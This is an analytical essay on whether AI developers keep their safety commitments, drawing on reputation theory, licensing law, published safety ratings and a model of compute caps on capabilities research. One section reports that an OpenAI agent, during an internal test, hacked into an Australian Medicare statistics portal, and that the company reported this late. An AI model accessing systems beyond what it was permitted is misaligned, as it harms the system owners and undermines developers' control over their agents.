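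Companies also differ in how openly they change a promise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks with what each developer said it had changed. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not clearly announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. These figures are approximate, because a language model did the first round of classification and no one besides Zhu classified the changes independently.

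So many developers in this sample have weakened their safety commitments that weakening hardly distinguishes one from another. They differ more in how openly they report the changes. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its scaling policy since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Nobody has shown that developers who announce their changes are better at keeping their promises, but their openness makes it easier to check.

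### Does a bad reputation carry over?

Scholars of international law have had much the same argument about states. The traditional view is that a state that breaks any treaty damages its standing as a partner in every other treaty. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that established states have several reputations at once. They compare this with hiring a teenager to build a website and finding that he can barely program. People who have just met him might also decide not to let him look after their house. Those who have known him for years, and have seen him do other jobs well, would only decide not to have him teach their daughter programming.

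Their explanation is that the burden of keeping an agreement rises and falls, and that different agreements become harder to keep for different reasons. A mild recession might make it harder for a state to repay its loans without making it any harder to comply with a pesticide treaty. When a state breaks one agreement, others should therefore lower their expectations that it will keep a second only if the burden of the second rises and falls for the same or similar reasons and the state values the second no more than the first.

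Developer A's missing test results meet the first condition. It skipped them to get ahead of a rival, and a rival's progress would also make the cap hard to keep. Rates as far apart as 30% for keepers and 60% for breakers are therefore plausible. If Developer A had instead broken a promise to pay for university research because its sales were poor, the rates might be 40% for keepers and 45% for breakers, and the estimate would fall only from 60% to 57%.

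The second condition depends on how much the cap is worth to Developer A. If keeping the cap helps the company win government contracts, while hardly anyone cares about the test results, then the broken promise is weaker evidence about whether it will keep the cap. If Developer A values the test results at least as highly as the cap, the pressure that made it break its promise about the results should be enough to make it give up the cap too.

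In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) responds to Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who saw the idea of multiple reputations as a reason to doubt that reputation does much to hold multilateral treaties together. Guzman accepts that states may have more than one reputation, though he finds it implausible that these are completely separate. He denies that having several reputations makes reputation weak. If only a state's conduct on trade affects its reputation on trade, each broken trade promise damages that reputation more than it would damage a single overall reputation. The effect is weaker where a state has little interest in future agreements.

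Guzman also asks when keeping a promise should improve anyone's opinion of the party that made it. If Iceland and Lesotho promised not to invade each other, neither would earn any credit for complying, because neither was going to invade anyway. The companies that scored full marks on watermarking without making any images or audio are in much the same position. Similarly, Developer A earns little trust by staying under 20% while it has a comfortable lead and most of its customers want more chips for ordinary use. It would earn much more by staying under 20% in the month after a rival overtook it. A breach that everyone expected is equally uninformative, because observers had already allowed for it.

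Downs and Jones's test is the more useful starting point for judging AI developers, because it focuses on the pressures behind each promise. But it may understate how far dishonesty about one promise carries over to another. A state's trade and environment ministries can behave quite differently, whereas in a company the same few executives and lawyers may decide both when to report an incident and how to describe the use of compute. If they mislead people about one, it is reasonable to doubt what they say about the other, even though the burdens of keeping the two promises have little in common.

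Downs and Jones also warn that when a government punishes a state in one area for what it did in another, it does not necessarily believe the state is unreliable in both. Governments sometimes choose an area because punishment hurts most there. A government could likewise delay Developer A's data-centre permit because of the late incident report. That might be sensible policy, but it would not mean that anyone in the government expected Developer A to break its cap.

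### What licensing authorities take into account

Government agencies that grant licences have to decide which past conduct matters, and some have written down how they do it. US law includes "character" among the qualifications of an applicant for a broadcasting licence. In a 1986 policy statement, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) narrowed this to whether the applicant was likely to deal truthfully with the FCC and obey its rules. Breaking broadcasting rules counted, but other misconduct generally counted only if a court or agency had already ruled on it and it was of certain kinds, such as fraud against another part of government. In 1990 the FCC moved partway back towards considering general reputation by counting all felony convictions, reasoning that a willingness to break serious laws is relevant to whether an applicant will obey the FCC's rules.

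A court case from before the 1986 policy shows how much weight candour can carry. In *RKO General v. FCC* (1981), a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to take away RKO's Boston television licence. The court relied solely on RKO's lack of candour with the FCC, including its failure to disclose a securities investigation into its parent company. It declined to uphold the decision on the FCC's other grounds, which included the parent's anti-competitive business practices.

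The Atomic Energy Act also mentions the character of applicants for licences to run nuclear plants. It allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revoke a licence for a material false statement in the application. But the commission limits which of an owner's past faults a plant's opponents can raise. In a 1999 decision about the Zion plant in Illinois, it required a direct and obvious relationship between the character issue and the licensing decision in dispute.

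Federal contractors face a broader test, since they must have a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. An agency can also debar a company, or bar it from new contracts for a period, on grounds that include bribery, false statements and falsified records. Since 2008 the grounds have also included knowingly failing to disclose, in good time, credible evidence of certain crimes connected with a government contract. When deciding whether to debar a contractor, officials consider whether it promptly reported the misconduct and disciplined the people responsible. Debarment is meant to protect the government in future, and the rules forbid officials to use it as a punishment.

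An authority that applied these tests to Developer A would probably ignore the lobbying, which is lawful and involves no deception. It would consider the missing test results, because they concern a safety promise, and would look more closely at the late incident report, because it would depend on such reports. It would want to know whether the report was late because Developer A was slow or because it was hiding something.

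### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's late report of a breach in Australia raises the same question. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

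OpenAI emailed its warning to an address for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency did not notice it until the following afternoon. The government was responsible for the further delay before the prime minister's office heard, nine days after the email arrived.

The breach bears on how well OpenAI can control its agents during tests, while the late report bears on its honesty. By the government's account, the breach did little damage. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, as far as it could find, no patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long" and that the manner of the notification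 was unacceptable, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. The limited damage does not excuse the delay, and more damage would not have been a reason to think OpenAI less honest.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he admitted that its response "was not good enough" and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He also said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that he apologised and described new measures, including immediate notice to anyone affected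 and a review of tests going back to November 2025.

Under the FCC's approach, a lack of candour involves an intention to deceive, and the public evidence does not show one here. OpenAI volunteered a breach that the Australian government had missed, when it could have kept quiet. But the wish to establish the facts does not explain why OpenAI could not send a short warning in August, while the portal was still vulnerable. The fairest reading is that OpenAI was slow to share bad news, which is a less serious fault than concealment.

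Invented numbers can again illustrate how to weigh Developer A's late report. Suppose candid developers report such an incident promptly 60% of the time, late 35% of the time and never 5% of the time. For developers that tend to conceal things, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. If the chance that Developer A is candid starts at 60%, a late report raises it to 64%, while a prompt one would have raised it to 90%. By reporting late, Developer A loses most of the credit it could have earned, but on these figures it still looks better than if it had said nothing. However, a developer that tends to conceal things might report late 50% of the time if outside investigators were already going through its records, because it would expect to get caught. A late report would then lower the chance that Developer A is candid to 51%. It therefore matters that, on Kwon's account, Australia might never have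 found out for itself.

Other records can mislead here. OpenAI had scored 100% for sharing information under the White House commitments, partly because an agreement gave a US government institute access to its models. That score did not show how quickly it would warn an Australian agency. Comparing how many incidents each company admitted would also mislead, because a company that searches harder tends to find more. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, but nobody can judge how reliable that answer is without knowing how thoroughly it had looked.

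Kwon also said at that hearing that the share of OpenAI's computing power it used to improve alignment had "substantially increased", to a "low double-digit percentage". The Medicare delay is weak evidence that this figure is wrong, but better evidence that people outside OpenAI would hear late if the share later fell. The same worry applies to Developer A, and a deadline would deal with much of it. If the cap required Developer A to report any month above 20% within three days, a late report would itself be a breach, and nobody would have to guess at the reasons for the delay.

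## Overall ratings compared with item-by-item assessment

Customers and job applicants often ask how responsible Developer A is overall, not just whether it will keep its cap, and several organisations try to answer them by publishing grades. To produce a grade, a rater chooses which areas of conduct count, scores the company in each, weights the scores and adds them up.

Suppose a rater chooses four areas and scores Developer A and its rival, Developer B, out of 100.

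| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on capabilities research | 90 | 50 |
| Disclosure | 60 | 60 |
| Lobbying | 20 | 60 |
| Product safety | 30 | 60 |
| Overall, with equal weights | 50 | 57.5 |
| Overall, with 60% on the limit | 69 | 54 |
| Overall, if only the lowest score counts | 20 | 50 |

With equal weights, Developer B scores higher. If the limit counts for 60% and the other three areas split the remaining 40% equally, Developer A gets 0.6 × 90 + (0.4 / 3) × (60 + 20 + 30), or about 69, and Developer B gets 54. Developer A takes the lead once the limit's weight passes about 37%. A rater who fears runaway AI research will put most of the weight on the limit, while one who worries about chatbots harming children will put it on product safety. Both choices are reasonable, so the ranking depends on the rater's priorities as well as the companies' conduct.

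Weighting every area equally is also a choice, and its effect depends on how the rater divides the areas. If the rater splits lobbying into state and federal lobbying and gives each company its original lobbying score for both, Developer A's overall rating falls to 44 and Developer B's rises to 58.

All these averages let a strength offset a failure. A rater who objects to that can use the lowest score as the overall grade, or fail any company that scores below, say, 40 in any area. Developer A does badly under both rules. Such rules make sense when one failure ruins everything else, as a cracked pressure vessel does in an otherwise excellent reactor. Developer A's lobbying doesn't have that effect, because it doesn't put any chips back into capabilities research. The rules are better suited to judging the parts of a single safeguard. For example, the cap fails if nobody can check the compute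 records, however well it is worded.

### Two published ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a prominent overall rating. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each grading the companies in the domains they knew. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

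Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Anthropic led five of the six domains and got the same letter grade as OpenAI in the sixth, so almost any set of weights would put it first. The weights matter more lower in the ranking. Meta finished fourth and Z.ai fifth, but Z.ai got a C- for current harms and Meta got a D-. Z.ai would overtake Meta if current harms made up half the grade.

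Readers can learn very little about a single promise from the overall grade. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain and keeps each expert's grades confidential, so nobody outside can work out how much one promise contributed. For example, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February, between two editions of the index. The experts criticised the change, and the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse it. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was still C+, unchanged from the previous winter, and its B- for safety frameworks was the highest in that domain.

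The institute also publishes the evidence behind each indicator, which is much more useful for this purpose. But most of it comes from the companies, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume they are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. None of the 37 indicators specifically covers a cap on research compute, so an expert who wanted to credit Developer A's cap would have to count it under a broader indicator, such as the one on existential safety strategy.

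In a more detailed study from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores came with quotations from the framework, the reason for the score and a suggestion for improvement. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

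They also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the best practices together scored 75% and the median was 20%. Combining Developers A and B in the same way gives a company with 90 for its limit and 60 for everything else. With equal weights, that averages 67.5, ten points more than either developer scores. This kind of score is useful against a developer that calls a commitment impractical, because it shows that a competitor has already made it.

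A reader who cares about one promise can look up whether a company's framework contained it, and in what words. For instance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The reader cannot learn whether a company with a better score ever carried out an audit, because the researchers scored only documents. They also assessed whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. The scores would miss anything useful that a company does but never wrote down. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a framework that still contained the pause pledge.

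Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they are not fully independent. For its safety-frameworks domain, the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their study, although the institute's own experts decided the grades.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* gives an overall verdict without any scores. The Center for AI Safety published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In three sentences, it says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. The signatories conclude that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and that people must reject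 its "reckless attempt to amass power".

At least 80 people had signed at launch, according to The National, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,000 by 24 November. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed.

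Hendrycks treats this range as a strength. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes him saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. The range shows that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond one camp. But Elmore and Verdon are unlikely to have the same idea of a safe AI company. She presumably objects most to the racing, and he to the lobbying for regulation. When people reach the same verdict for different reasons, readers can learn little from their agreement about how serious any one charge is.

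Some of the signatories have ties to the AI Safety Index. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre runs it, and David Krueger was one of the seven experts who graded the companies. Their signatures are compatible with Anthropic ranking first, because the best of nine companies can still be unsafe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi similarly writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what is needed.

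The Center for AI Safety made three charges when it announced the statement, and some are better supported than others. The first, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, is well documented. Mint reports that Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in its share filing, in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic also warned investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. That disclosed the danger to them, but it did not remove the tension between warning about the technology and promoting it.

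The second charge, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, is true. The word "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic marked up the changes in public.

The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken state AI safety bills, is the most contested. Amodei counts California's SB 53 among the good things Anthropic has done. In October, critics attacked Anthropic over a leaked draft of a federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that Congress should override state AI safety law only with a very strong federal standard, and said Anthropic would revise the wording. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replied that the draft did not meet that standard. Settling the dispute requires reading the bill, and an overall verdict on the company will not help.

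### Does safety branding invite an overall verdict?

The organisers of the statement acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence. They single Anthropic out because it presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead. Elmore had put the argument more bluntly in *Anthropic delenda est*, writing that Anthropic does the same harm as every company trying to build superintelligence, and adds a harm of its own by spreading the idea that superintelligence can be built safely so long as Anthropic builds it.

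On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that an obsession with safety "has been built into Anthropic's DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). People can test that claim only against the whole company's behaviour. This is a good argument for judging the company as a whole, but it doesn't follow that people should mark down each individual promise. If a food company calls itself healthy, critics may fairly examine everything it sells, but the accuracy of the sugar figure on one packet depends only on what is in that packet.

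A supporter of the statement could reply that praise for any single step strengthens Anthropic's brand, which helps it hire people and race faster. This is a real drawback of giving credit. Critics can reduce it by saying exactly what they are praising, but they cannot stop a company from quoting them selectively.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked it about the statement. The closest thing to an answer had come in October, when Amodei replied to a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. The list included deals for $500 billion of compute, the weakened scaling policy and the draft bill. Amodei's own list included aggressive filtering of dangerous biology, a delay to the model Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Both lists have nine items as thezvi reproduces them, so a simple count is a tie. Neither man weighted his items,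 so the lists cannot be added up. thezvi agreed that Amodei's items had required large sacrifices from Anthropic, but thought that in several cases circumstances had left it little choice.

thezvi's own criticism overlaps with the statement, though the website does not display his name among the signatories. The political commentator Dave Karpf had also separated an argument from the person making it, two months before the statement appeared. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and still argued that nobody should entrust Amodei with so much power.

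Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a more hostile reply, accused the signatories' own organisations of seeking power over AI through limits on chips and research. Some of these organisations certainly want strict controls, but the accusation does not rebut any of the charges against Anthropic. The reply judges the statement by its signatories' wider conduct.

The better objection to overall ratings is that a company has less reason to take the next good step if critics will call it unsafe whatever it does. Amodei's hope that rivals will copy Anthropic's practices depends on recruits giving companies credit for particular practices. Stelling and colleagues expect public scores to encourage improvement, especially detailed scores that show a company what to fix.

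The earlier example shows when this objection applies. Suppose Developer A's limit had first scored 50 and the company raised that to 90. With equal weights, its overall grade would rise from 40 to 50. If only the lowest score counted, the grade would stay at 20, and Developer A would get no credit for moving hundreds of thousands of chips out of capabilities research. The objection is therefore strong against any verdict that no single step could change, but much weaker against a critic who calls the company unsafe and still says plainly that the limit is good.

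Averaging also creates a bad incentive. If four areas are weighted equally, a 40-point improvement in any of them raises the overall score by ten points, so a developer that wants a better grade will choose the easiest improvement. Publishing more documents is usually easier than giving up research. With separate scores, a developer can get credit for capping its research while readers can still see its record on lobbying.

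There is little evidence about whether praise or condemnation works better. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait less than two weeks after the statement, which might suggest that condemnation works, but Anthropic had disclosed a training delay in October and may have been planning the wait for some time. thezvi also doubts some of the evidence for praise. He worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will say they admire a practice, leading rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

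### Praise, trust and taking part

People arguing over the statement often conflate three decisions that need different amounts of evidence. The first is whether to praise an act. To praise Developer A for its cap, people need to know what the cap changed, what the developer gave up, and whether it would have happened anyway. They don't need to know about the lobbying. To praise the company's motives as well, they would need to know more about it, since a developer might accept a cap because it had run short of money for research.

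People need to consider more of a company's record when deciding whether to trust it, but how much depends on what they are trusting it to do. To decide whether to believe Developer A's compute reports, they should look at how honestly it has reported other things and, as the example of the broken promise showed, whether it has given way under similar pressure. Karpf had in mind the much greater trust involved in letting a chief executive influence the pace of a whole industry. People who grant that trust cannot know which pressures he will face, so almost any part of his record could matter.

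People deciding whether to invest in a company or work for it need to consider its whole record, because an investor cannot fund the 14-day wait alone. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised can pay for chips and lobbying as well as safety research. Tegmark therefore had good reason to address investors when he urged them to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". Investors also need to know who could change the company's direction later. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but NPR reports that the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them.

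For employees, even a developer's whole record may not settle whether to work there. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). They agreed about the danger, but only Coxon had resigned. Employees also have to ask what they could change from inside. Someone who thinks Developer A's lobbying is disgraceful could reasonably take a job checking its compute records, but would find a job in its lobbying office much harder to justify.

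## How a narrow limit moves effort to what it does not cover

When Developer A cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its fleet, it frees 450,000 chips, all of which it can keep running. In Dean and Larsen's allocation, most of them go to customers. Judging whether the cap reduces risk requires knowing how those chips are used. Displacement is a permitted shift of effort from what a limit covers to what it doesn't. It differs from a hidden breach because Developer A could do all of it openly and pass every audit.

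### When one task crowds out another

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The scores reflect basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher spends more time on the skills and less on the rest. In the model, people willingly do some work that nobody rewards, but paying for the measured work draws them away from it.

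Let t₁ be the effort the teacher puts into test preparation and t₂ the effort put into everything else. The teacher gets a bonus α for each unit of t₁ and bears a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), so the teacher chooses both efforts to make αt₁ − C as large as possible. If a bigger bonus raises t₁ by one unit, t₂ changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂. Here C₁₂ is how much extra test preparation adds to the cost of a further hour on the other work, and C₂₂ is how quickly the other work becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it. If an extra unit of each effort is worth B₁ and B₂ to the school, the school's gain from one more unit of test preparation, before it pays the bonus, is:

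B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

The bonus does no harm to the other work if C₁₂ is zero or negative, which means the tasks don't compete or doing one makes the other easier. It backfires if the second term is larger than the first. For example, if each hour of test preparation takes half an hour from classroom discussion, and an hour of discussion is worth three times as much, the school gains 1 and loses 1.5.

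Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and that sometimes a flat salary is best. They also pointed out that an employer can encourage a task by restricting whatever competes with it.

A cap works like a bonus in reverse, pushing effort out of one activity and into others. Suppose a fraction s of the displaced chips goes to work that the cap doesn't count, and this work is h times as dangerous per chip as the research it replaces. If the other displaced chips do no harm, the cap keeps a fraction 1 − sh of its benefit. For example, if a third of Developer A's displaced chips went to uncounted work half as dangerous per chip as capabilities research, the cap would keep five sixths of its benefit. If the developer's total number of chips is fixed, s cannot be more than 1, so the cap backfires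 only if the uncounted work is more dangerous per chip than the research it replaces.

This also helps show whether the cap could make Developer A worse at keeping its other promises. Lobbyists don't use many chips, so the cap probably has little effect on lobbying. But if the same small team writes the incident reports and the compute reports, a strict monthly deadline for compute figures could delay the incident reports. Developer A could avoid this by hiring more people, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the cap.

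### Cruisers and warheads

Two arms-control agreements show what can happen when a limit covers only part of what the parties compete over. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of five powers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, although no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches.

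Navies soon began building up to that ceiling. By the end of 1928, Japan had laid down twelve cruisers with guns of about 8 inches, and Britain had laid down fifteen for its own navy and Australia's. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit the number of cruisers, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited these heavy cruisers to eighteen for the United States, fifteen for Britain and its dominions, and twelve for Japan.

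The 1922 treaty still achieved something, despite the shift to cruisers. The United States alone cancelled six unfinished battleships of 43,200 tons each, or about 259,000 tons. Its later allowance for heavy cruisers was 180,000 tons, and a ton of cruiser was less powerful than a ton of battleship. Navies would also have built some of the cruisers anyway, to replace old ones. In the formula's terms, the displacement was large, but sh was still well below 1.

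The SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which were silos on land and tubes on submarines, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had 1,054 silos and could have up to 710 tubes. The Soviet Union had about 1,618 silos by American estimates and could have up to 950 tubes.

By the late 1970s, the United States had installed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. These 1,046 launchers, which had previously held missiles that could each attack only one target, now carried roughly 6,600 separately aimed warheads. The Soviet Union later put as many as ten warheads on each of 308 SS-18 missiles.

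The United States had tested such missiles in 1968 and deployed the first in 1970, so the freeze didn't start this. But it left extra warheads as an obvious way to add striking power without breaking the agreement. A count of launchers would have shown full compliance throughout.

In the cruiser case, effort moved to something the limit didn't count, and in the warhead case, each side got more out of every unit the limit counted. Developer A could do both by helping a customer do AI research on chips outside the capped category and by finding ways to learn more from each of the 190,000 chips it still uses for capabilities research.

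### A share is not an amount

The simplest permitted route is to buy more chips. To see how much this matters, we need some rule that connects research compute with the pace of research. A common simplification is that pace varies with compute raised to a power:

new pace / old pace = (new research compute / old research compute)^exponent

With an exponent of 0.5, pace varies with the square root of compute. Developer A goes from 640,000 research chips to 190,000, which is 29.7% of what it had. The square root of 0.297 is about 0.55, so cutting research compute by 70% cuts the pace by only about 45%. If the fleet then doubles, 19% of the fleet is 380,000 chips, and the pace rises to about 77% of today's.

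| Exponent | 190,000 research chips (today's fleet) | 380,000 (fleet doubles) | 760,000 (fleet quadruples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69% | 86% | 105% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 77% | 109% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 69% | 113% |

Once the fleet has quadrupled, research goes faster than it does today at every exponent in the table, and Developer A is still keeping its promise. Quadrupling could take about a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. At that rate, a fleet doubles in about six months.

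The cap would still slow research. Without it, with an exponent of 0.5, Developer A's pace would be 141% after its fleet doubled, so 77% is a reduction of 45%. A cap on a share slows research by the same proportion however large the fleet gets, but doesn't keep it below any fixed speed. To do that, Developer A would have to cap the amount of compute it uses for research. If it held research at 190,000 H100-equivalents, the share would have to fall to 9.5% when the fleet doubled and to under 5% when it quadrupled. Developers would resist this much more strongly, since it would rule out using any new chips for capabilities research.

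Nobody knows the right exponent. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. The AI Futures Project, which publishes the proposals by Dean, Larsen and Lifland, has a higher estimate. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the group estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.7.

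These estimates don't necessarily conflict. While people do most of the research, extra chips mainly let them run more experiments, and they still need time to think of the experiments and interpret them. Once AI systems do the research, extra chips let developers run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. So we should expect the exponent to rise, and a cap to slow research more, as AI takes over more of the work. An exponent of 0.3 would be plausible only if a shortage of something other than compute, such as good ideas, were holding research back.

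### Work that moves outside the company

Developer A can also keep its research share low while capabilities research continues elsewhere. Lifland worries that a company could do AI research through models it offers to outside customers and then bring that research back in-house, or use other developers' models for its own research. In Developer A's new allocation, ordinary customer use grows from 190,000 chips to 510,000. If some of those customers are AI companies using its models to design better models, part of the research has moved outside Developer A rather than stopped.

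Chips can also move between companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI. If only Developer A had a cap, it could rent its freed chips to a rival, which could use them for the research Developer A had given up. A common cap on the leading developers would close that route but leave others, since Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025.

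Outside compute is one of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most. On the proposal's website, they note that a developer could exploit it without explicit deception by arranging its work to suit the measure. They want each disclosure to include an explicit claim that the company isn't doing this. That would be an improvement, because a developer that shifted its work this way would then be making a false statement, but somebody would still have to find out what happens on chips that Developer A doesn't run.

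Limits on US developers might also slow developers outside their scope. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow its work. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and buy training materials at lower prices after American companies have paid a premium for them. If American progress slows, they have less to follow. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, American and Chinese research are partly complements. A narrow limit can therefore have good effects outside its scope as well as bad ones, though the size of this benefit depends on how well Chinese developers could manage alone.

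### Software overhang

Lifland uses the term "software overhang" for the unused improvements that build up while a developer delays a training run. These improvements could cause a jump in capabilities when the run goes ahead, and they are also worth stealing. If China obtained them, or they leaked to other developers, the recipients could use them before the developer that delayed.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, meaning that after a year of better methods, the same chips do the work of 3.5 times as many. If Anthropic's research on methods continued at that rate during its six-week training delay, its January run would be like a November run on about 16% more chips. A year's delay would produce a much bigger jump.

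A developer might not recover all the lost progress. Some methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers can't find out which without large training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that impressive new systems attract more people to the field, whose work speeds up later progress. If nobody trains such systems for two years, some of those people may never join. Frightening capabilities could have the opposite effect by turning people against AI, but AI Impacts expects new systems to speed up progress on balance, which makes a full catch-up less likely.

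Even a partial catch-up could be dangerous. Two years of progress spread over two years would give safety researchers a series of models to study, each slightly stronger than the last. If the same progress arrived all at once, they would have to go straight from a familiar model to a much stronger one. But they would also have had two more years to prepare, so which path is safer depends on how much they can learn about strong models by studying weaker ones.

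Developer A's cap creates less of a software overhang than a training delay would, because it also covers the experiments that improve methods. This is one of Lifland's main arguments for slowing software progress as well as training runs. But the cap can create a chip overhang. If Developer A ended it tomorrow, it could put 450,000 chips back into capabilities research, and with an exponent of 0.5 the pace would rise by about 84%. If its fleet doubled before the cap ended, the pace would jump from 77% of today's level to 141%.

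Forethought makes the same objection, on a far larger scale, to *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 while they keep building chips. By Forethought's account, total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033. If ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, 100 times makes it 25 times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, after another 100-fold increase, it could take as little as a day. The AI Futures Project wants the extra compute partly because it could help make AI safer, and the compute becomes dangerous only if the deal breaks down. Because of that risk, anyone designing a cap should also plan how to lift it gradually.

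### The estimate of a one-year delay

Dean and Larsen expect a 15% cap starting in January 2027 to cause a one-year delay. This estimate applies only if developers comply with the cap and cannot gain much capability from compute it does not count. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail. Since they think a year is probably not enough on its own, they want governments to follow the cap with Plan A or an international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

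Fleet growth limits how large the delay could be. Suppose Developer A cuts research from 64% to 15% of its fleet, and the fleet quadruples every year with or without the cap. After about 12.6 months, 15% of the fleet will be as many chips as 64% is today. From then on, Developer A will have the research compute it would have had 12.6 months earlier without the cap. It can't fall further behind than that, whatever the exponent, because it also keeps what it learned in the first 12.6 months.

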